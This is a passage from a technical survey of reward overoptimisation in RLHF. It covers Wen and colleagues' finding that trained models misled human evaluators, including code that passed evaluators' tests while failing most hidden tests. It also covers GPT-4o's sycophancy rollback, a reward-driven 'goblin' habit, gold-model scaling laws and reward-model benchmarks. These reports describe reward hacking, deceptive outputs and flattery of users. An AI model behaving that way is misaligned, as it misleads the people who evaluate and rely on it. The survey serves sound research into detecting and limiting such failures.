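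The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs now often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

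Wen and colleagues checked the cause in two ways. They confirmed that evaluators spent as much time on outputs produced after PPO as on those produced before it. They also trained models on the true reward, which was the correct answer for reading and the full set of tests for programming. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than PPO itself, were responsible for the misleading answers.

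The effect was also hard to detect from the model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a classifier that takes these activations as input, on their programming model, and it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind the reading results. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never received the passage during PPO. The reward models therefore scored arguments about a text without being able to check them against it, which changes how to interpret the results.

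The policy usually lacked the necessary information too, because the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that 86–88% did not. A policy that answered the remaining questions perfectly and guessed the others would be right only about 57% of the time. In the original experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy fell from about 52% before PPO to 50% after. When Chandna and colleagues repeated that training, the policies gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

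They then corrected the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward by giving both the reward model and the policy the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason before choosing an answer. This time PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. To test the effect of the missing text, they kept the other changes but removed the passage from the reward model's input and shortened it again for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement.

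Chandna and colleagues also conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared in this last test, because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. This conclusion depends on their definition of reward hacking. A policy that guesses between two options is already about 50% accurate, so its accuracy can't fall much further, and distortion still grows if the reward rises while accuracy stays at 50%. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would have found the wrong answers more convincing.

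They also did not rerun the task-specific reward or the programming task. The programming task's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This limit may have encouraged dense programs that were harder to read.

Wen's team told the critics that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often cannot check everything either. The original paper did not explain this choice. Without the passage, a reward model can only reward features that tend to accompany correct answers, such as confident and consistent arguments. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot failed for a similar reason when its reward model had no information about where the food was. The reading experiment shows what can happen when a reward model cannot check the facts, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens when developers supply the relevant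 text.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI encountered a flawed reward in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

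OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

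OpenAI has not published the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how much they can matter. Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 0.3 points and raises the reward from user ratings by 0.5. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and the user-rating reward has 20%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.14. With equal weights, it raises the combined reward by 0.10.

If 10% of the reference model's responses contain flattery and $\beta$ is 0.05, the optimal policy flatters in 0.7% of responses with the first set of weights and in 45% with the second, even though only the weights on the two rewards differ. A signal that was harmless at a low weight can therefore cause problems when developers increase its weight or weaken another signal that offset it.

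OpenAI's tests before the release gave conflicting results. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets, generally looked good, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy specifically, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

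The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it measured some of the same things. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics it uses in such trials. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test based on those ratings. The expert testers were more likely to notice the problem because they judged whether the behaviour was desirable, not whether users liked it.

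OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which stores information from a user's earlier conversations. The company has not published results from training with each change removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't say which reinforcement-learning algorithm it used, or whether a reward model learned to predict the ratings.

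The explanation is plausible, since labellers also sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. But ratings from ChatGPT users differ from the comparisons in ordinary preference data because the user giving the thumbs-up is the one being flattered, while a paid labeller often judges an answer to somebody else's question. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between training on feedback from users and from annotators, and accept that user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

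### Goblins and gremlins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI traced most of the increase to training for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This concentration alone does not prove that the reward caused the habit, because the personality's instructions called for playful language. OpenAI accepts that those instructions partly explain it.

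The company compared outputs that the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs containing either word.

Comparing outputs for the same task was the right choice because the covariance identity applies to responses to the same prompt. Comparing outputs across different prompts might have shown only that questions about fantasy games received higher scores.

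The comparison does not show why these outputs scored higher. Responses that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and that playfulness, rather than the word, may have raised their scores. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the responses again. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it also does not show how large the difference in reward was.

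The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the frequency of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without them. This would happen if training raised the log-odds of the words by a similar amount with or without the instructions, which is plausible because the model uses the same parameters in both cases.

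OpenAI then found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model. The company reuses some of its models' outputs as training data, so a habit that one model learns through reinforcement learning can pass to the next through imitation. The search also found out-of-place mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

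This route would also weaken the protection from a KL penalty. If the reference model learned the habit from its fine-tuning data, keeping the habit does not increase the penalty, and the penalty opposes training that would remove it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creature words and filtered the words from its training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4. But OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the words.

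The post doesn't mention PPO or specify the form of the reward. The reward might have come from a model trained on human preferences, or from a language model following written instructions to grade playfulness. If a language model graded from instructions, the error didn't come from a spurious feature in preference data, but reinforcement learning would amplify it in the same way.

### Flatter summaries

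The KL penalty might also cause an unwanted change in tone, according to Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (August 2026). They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. After preference training, the summaries contained fewer emotional words. For example, a neutral statement of fact might replace a phrase such as "deeply concerning".

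The researchers used a classifier to score the sentiment of each summary, then calculated the variance of the scores. A lower variance means more of the summaries were close to neutral. The final column below is calculated from their results.

| Training | $\beta$ | Sentiment variance | Change from supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 0.210 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
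| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |

The paper summarises these reductions as 30–40% for PPO and 25–30% for DPO, but some individual results fall well outside both ranges. PPO reduced the variance more than DPO at the two values of $\beta$ tested with both methods. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the PPO versions more neutral.

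Krasitskii and colleagues mainly blame the KL penalty, because the variance of PPO's summaries fell as they increased $\beta$. But a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so a large enough $\beta$ should return the variance to 0.210. Instead, the variance was furthest from 0.210 when the penalty was strongest. Unstable training or a coding error could explain this, or the penalty may not have been strong enough to reverse the trend.

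Their other main evidence comes from dividing the training gradient into parts for the reward, the KL penalty and PPO's clipping. They attribute about 82% of the negative influence on emotional words to the penalty. But in their results, each part's positive and negative shares add up to 100%, and the negative shares are 58% for the reward, 82% for the penalty and 75% for clipping. The 82% therefore appears to be the negative share of the penalty's own influence, not the penalty's share of all negative influence.

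A further experiment supports their explanation. When the researchers weakened the penalty on emotional words only, the variance rose from 0.121 to as much as 0.167. However, weakening the penalty also let the policy use those words more freely wherever the reward favoured them, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary penalty had suppressed them.

The reward model may also have contributed. Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that neutral wording is a safe choice when people disagree about emotional language, and that the preference data may favour it. That would fit the DPO results, where summaries also became more neutral. Researchers could test this by having people and the reward model compare emotional and neutral versions of the same summary.

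## Measuring the gap with a stand-in for the true reward

PPO records the proxy reward at every step, but calculating reward distortion also requires an estimate of the true reward. The earliest measurements for language models relied on people to judge the policy's responses. Later studies instead used other reward models, which can score millions of responses cheaply but make their own errors.

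### Judgements from people

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several summarisation policies against the same early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the ones the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with the labellers' choices.

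One policy in the series had a divergence of 250 from the reference model. Assuming the unit is nats and the summaries had 48 tokens, this is 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

The researchers also compared their reward models with ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. They optimised each score by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score, and they tried values of n up to 2,048. The reward models were flawed but still better targets than ROUGE. Optimising ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and labellers liked its best summaries substantially less.

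Human judgements are expensive because every policy needs a new set. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 625 comparisons, and plotting a curve requires many such estimates.

### Splitting the preference data

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a check that required fewer resources. They split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. PPO maximised the score from the "train" model, while the "test" model scored the same policy without influencing it. They repeated this with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

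The two scores were close early in training, but later the test model's score fell below the train model's. Larger reward models were more robust. When the researchers trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, the 52-billion-parameter test model eventually gave poor scores to the policies trained against small reward models.

A split like this can reveal errors that come from having too few comparisons, such as rewarding a rare phrase by chance, but not errors that both reward models learn from their halves of the data. In the earlier regression example, both models would give length a weight of 0.29, so both scores would rise as the policy padded its answers. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their train and test models may fail in the same way.

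They also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of the policy from different points in training. The policy improved significantly, but not by the amounts the reward model's scores predicted. They attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

Bai and colleagues noticed that the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling a small change to a policy doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. For example, if a policy uses some phrase in 50% of its responses, raising the share to 55% gives a divergence of 0.005 nats, and raising it to 60% gives 0.020.

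### The gold-model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI let a reward model play the part of the labellers. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for validation.
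2. They trained proxy reward models of different sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining comparisons.
3. They optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling.
4. The gold model scored the resulting responses, and the researchers compared its scores with the proxy's.

To make the scores comparable, they shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's responses averaged zero. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1 and rescaled the proxies so that differences in score matched the gold model's preference probabilities. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

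Best-of-n has a convenient property for these measurements, because its KL divergence depends only on n. Suppose no two responses have the same score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the starting model's responses that score below a given one. Best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

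The divergence is 1.8 nats for the best of 16 responses, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt. PPO can reach much larger divergences because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

### Two curves for the gold reward

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

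$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model and its data. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4 for a PPO run. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\ln d$, which is zero when $\ln d$ is 1.5, so the gold reward peaks at 1.8, at a divergence of about 20 nats. It returns to zero when $\ln d$ is 2.5, at about 148 nats. For simplicity, the table assumes that the proxy reward equals $d$, since Gao and colleagues found that proxy rewards rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

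| KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −1.6 | 17.5 |

At the peak, the gap of 2.7 is already larger than the gold reward, so most of the apparent improvement is false even though the policy is at its best. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, and any divergence between 10 and 40 nats gives at least 92% of the maximum gold reward. After the peak, the gold reward falls, but the proxy reward doesn't indicate this.

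For best-of-n, a curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ peaks at a gold reward of 1.25, at 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. The gold reward falls only to 1.16 by 60,000 samples, and erasing the whole gain would take about 200 billion.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula fitted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than fitting the data used to choose it. The PPO formula has less support near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, and Gao and colleagues say it probably does not hold there.

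They also considered what causes the two parts of each curve. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward partly selects for noise. When the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward on average. This slows the improvement but cannot reverse it, so such noise cannot explain the fall.

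Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, as in the earlier straight-line example of length and quality. They report that optimised InstructGPT models did write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

### What changes the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell. In the PPO runs, $\alpha$ was almost the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ decreased smoothly as the proxy grew. The formula is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example above moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1.

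More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped very little. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686 and four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to beat chance, but Gao and colleagues caution that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this finding.

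Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. It started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that larger networks often earned less true reward in their simulated tasks. The two studies used different tasks and rewards, and a comparison of two language models is too small to settle whether policy size matters.

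Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so it widened the gap. The formula for the optimal policy explains the higher proxy reward, because the policy that is optimal under the penalty has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence. The gold reward depended only on the divergence, so the penalty affected it in much the same way as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They left the penalty out of their other PPO experiments.

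PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also started to fall at a much higher divergence. A policy can change in ways that affect neither reward but still add to the divergence, so 20 nats from PPO and 20 nats from best-of-n are not equal amounts of optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same difference with human labellers, who rated the two methods' summaries about equally at equal proxy reward, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

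The PPO formula also gives a prediction for developers who replace the reward model several times during training. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with a reward model trained on fresh data, adding up the rounds gives

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

In the worked example, four rounds would raise the gold reward at 20 nats from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. The formula also predicts that adding rounds increases the gold reward without limit, so it must fail when the rounds become short enough.

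### Errors that a gold model hides

The gold model is not the true reward. If $g$ is the gold score, reward distortion has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - r^*] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - g] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g - r^*]$$

Experiments with a gold model measure $r-g$ and treat the gold error, $g-r^*$, as zero. By the covariance identity from the PPO discussion, the average gold error grows if the gold model tends to overrate responses with high proxy scores. Suppose flattery adds 0.5 to the proxy score and 0.4 to the gold score but makes no answer better. If the policy goes from never flattering to always flattering, the experiment will measure a distortion of 0.1 and an improvement of 0.4, when the true distortion is 0.5 and the true improvement is zero.

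Shared errors of this kind are likely. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gold and proxy models all had the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. A proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would show no distortion, even if the gold model was poor. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward signal trained on AI judges' labels inherits the judges' blind spots and linguistic biases. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human preferences.

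In one of their examples, the gold model gave a score that few people would accept. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy ranked "A sponge" highest of 10 responses, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. It ranked a description of a tornado highest of 100, with a gold score of −0.34, which looks like a clear case of overoptimisation. But it ranked a description of a pothole highest of 30,000, and that had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the right answer.

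The gold model can also exaggerate the problem. It was trained on people's rankings of ordinary responses, so its scores for heavily optimised ones may be wrong too. The gold score could fall merely because the responses are unlike those in its training data. The rise and fall are probably real, because Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges, but the peak may be in a different place when people provide the labels. The improvements that Ackermann and colleagues measured with an 8-billion-parameter gold model are uncertain for the same reason.

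Human labels also have limits, as Wen and colleagues showed. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers' mistakes add a source of overoptimisation that the gold-model experiment leaves out. The experiment's labels also contain no noise, since the response with the higher gold score is always labelled as the better one.

A plot of rewards against KL divergence also does not show which features of the responses changed. In the earlier example, raising a phrase from 2% of responses to 75% takes 2.4 nats of divergence, whether the phrase is a polite closing, a useful warning or an invented statistic.

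Averages over all prompts can also hide differences. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. When the researchers separated the prompts, the policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were well within the range. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness.

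Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating their curves to more capable systems. They did not expect their own models to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they say the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Later tests of the curves

The rise and fall can occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* and, according to Aouad and colleagues, found the same inverted U. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) present the same pattern as a general diagram in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

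Aouad and colleagues examined how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. Their gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, is more than ten times as large as the InstructGPT model that Gao and colleagues used. Their proxies belong to a different model family, Qwen3, so they are less likely to share the gold model's errors than the proxies in the earlier study, although they still learn from the gold model's labels.

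The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

This peak rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$. More data kept helping, but each further gain required many more comparisons.

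The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. A formula based on $\log M$ alone explained 99.0% of the variance for the same proxy, and the difference in fit was not statistically significant. For larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The researchers also drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the preferences. The same formula then explained about 95 to 96% of the variance, and for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted slightly better.

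Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. If a policy may diverge from the reference model by at most $K$ nats, its average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

A budget of 2 nats limits the gain to $2\sigma$, and a budget of 8 nats limits it to $4\sigma$. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and, in this model, carry no information about any others. If $p$ is 1, the data and divergence limits are equal at 11.0 nats for 30,000 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000. Ten times as much data therefore justifies a budget only 2.3 nats larger and raises the maximum gain by 10%.

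These budgets do not translate directly to PPO, which uses more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The theory can explain why the gain stops growing but not why the gold reward falls, because it leaves out how reward models go wrong. It assumes independent rewards, so a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models have to generalise from one response to another, and spurious features arise when they generalise badly. The proof that a policy can come close to the limit uses the exact expected gold reward given the comparisons as its proxy. This proxy is right on average for any policy that uses only those comparisons, so optimising it never causes distortion.

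Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and the formula for the optimal policy without training a policy. They applied the formula by giving more weight to sampled responses with higher proxy scores. Both methods can only choose among responses the reference model has already generated, whereas PPO can produce responses that would almost never appear in such a sample, like the random characters and unfinished words in the Icelandic summaries. The researchers name human preferences and policy training as next steps. Their proxies, like Gao and colleagues', output a score directly, so neither study shows whether the curves hold for generative reward models, which generate a written assessment before giving a score.

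## Testing reward models before and during training

Gold-model experiments show how overoptimisation tends to develop, but a developer about to start PPO needs to know whether a particular reward model is good enough. The developer could find out by training a policy with it and judging the result, but that would take a full training run for each candidate. Developers therefore usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses whose correct ranking is already known.

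### What a benchmark measures

In *RewardBench* (2024), each test item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model passes if it gives the chosen response the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds two more rejected responses to most items, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Its 1,865 prompts test factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

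A sixth set of prompts tests how a reward model handles ties between correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer. The score gaps among the correct answers should also be smaller than the gap between correct and wrong ones. Moya and colleagues' tie training is meant to teach this property.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, partly because they have to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. If the scores of right and wrong responses are normally distributed with equal spread, a reward model that picks the right response from two 90% of the time will pick it from four 78% of the time.

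Except for the ties, the benchmark records only whether the reward model ranked the right response first, not by how much. Its responses are also a fixed set from 20 language models and some human writers, so the benchmark, like held-out comparisons, cannot measure how well a reward model scores one policy's responses as training changes them.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

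Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts results from best-of-n sampling and PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a different benchmark using DPO and human votes.

| | Malik and colleagues, best of 16 | Malik and colleagues, PPO | Frick and colleagues, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models tested | 113 | 17 | 9 |
| Starting model | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
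| Measure of the result | Seven automatic tests | Nine automatic tests | 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena |
| Link with the benchmark | Correlation of 0.87 | Weak above a modest score | Correlation of 0.77 |

In the best-of-16 test, every reward model chose among the same responses, and the reward models with higher benchmark scores chose better ones. PPO results tracked benchmark scores less closely. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tests, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models led to worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO model.

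Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly with PPO. They had been built from a different model than the policy, or trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap, and other benchmarks did not predict it either. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's recipe to their own model and prompts, instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

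Distribution shift helps explain why the benchmark predicted best-of-16 better than PPO. Choosing the best of 16 responses moves only 1.8 nats from the starting model, and PPO can go much further. The PPO experiment may understate the problem, because the researchers reported each reward model's best checkpoint across several training settings. A run that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak. The automatic tests are also poor measures of qualities such as tone or flattery.

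Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama with DPO. Each reward model ranked 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its rankings were used to train one copy. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the copies without knowing which was which. The best copy scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172, a difference that corresponds to winning 56% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement over the original Llama, which scored 1,178. One of these four had 340 billion parameters, far more than any of the others.

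The best predictor was a reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the result, but Frick and colleagues had picked the nine reward models partly for their high *RewardBench* scores, and correlations within such a narrow group can differ greatly from those among reward models in general.

With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, and the best result among many tends to look better than it is. The successful benchmark and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena, so they both reflect its users' tastes. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, the correlations with the earlier votes fell slightly.

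Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the votes a little better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one category. This is plausible, but the difference is too small to establish it with only nine reward models. The experiment also left out the shift that PPO causes, because it used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses.

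For a test closer to overoptimisation, their benchmark includes prompts with 32 responses each, all marked correct or incorrect. Researchers can plot how often a reward model's top choice is correct as it chooses among more responses. On a set of programming problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of responses grew. Choosing the best of 32 moves only 2.5 nats from the starting model, so a decline this early is a strong warning. Finding no decline would be only weak evidence that the reward model would stay reliable in a long PPO run.

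*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. It reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks do.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy poorly if its scores for the policy's responses hardly differ. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by Razin and others (2025), which found that RLHF results depend on both the reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary across a policy's responses to the same prompt.

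The slope from the earlier example of compliments shows why. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are good and score $g$ points higher than the rest, the slope is $g\,p(1-p)$. Accuracy depends only on whether $g$ is positive, so dividing every score gap by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts the slope, and with it the speed of learning, to a tenth.

Compare two reward models for a policy that starts with 50% good answers on every prompt. The first is always right but separates good and bad answers by only 0.1 points. The second separates them by a full point but prefers the bad answer on 10% of prompts. With no KL penalty and a step size of 0.1, 200 updates give these results:

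| Reward model | Accuracy | Good answers after 200 updates | Good answers after unlimited updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Large gaps | 90% | 85% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model takes about 1,250 updates to overtake the other. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably choose the less accurate one, although it teaches the policy to give bad answers on a tenth of prompts.

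If all the gaps are too small by the same factor, the developer can multiply the scores by a constant. With a KL penalty, this has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Rescaling cannot fix a reward model that separates answers well on some prompts and barely on others. Variation in the scores is useful only if it reflects quality. A large bonus for flattery would make the scores vary more and teach the policy to flatter faster.

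### Changing one feature at a time

A benchmark score does not show which features a reward model rewards. OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without "goblin" left the same question open, because the two groups could also differ in playfulness. Counterfactual rewriting, the test described earlier for telling a reward model's errors from its labellers' biases, isolates a single feature. Researchers change that feature in a response $y$ to produce $y'$, keep the content, and average the change in score:

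$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big]$$

If the reward model scores padded versions 0.2 points higher on average, padding earns a reward.

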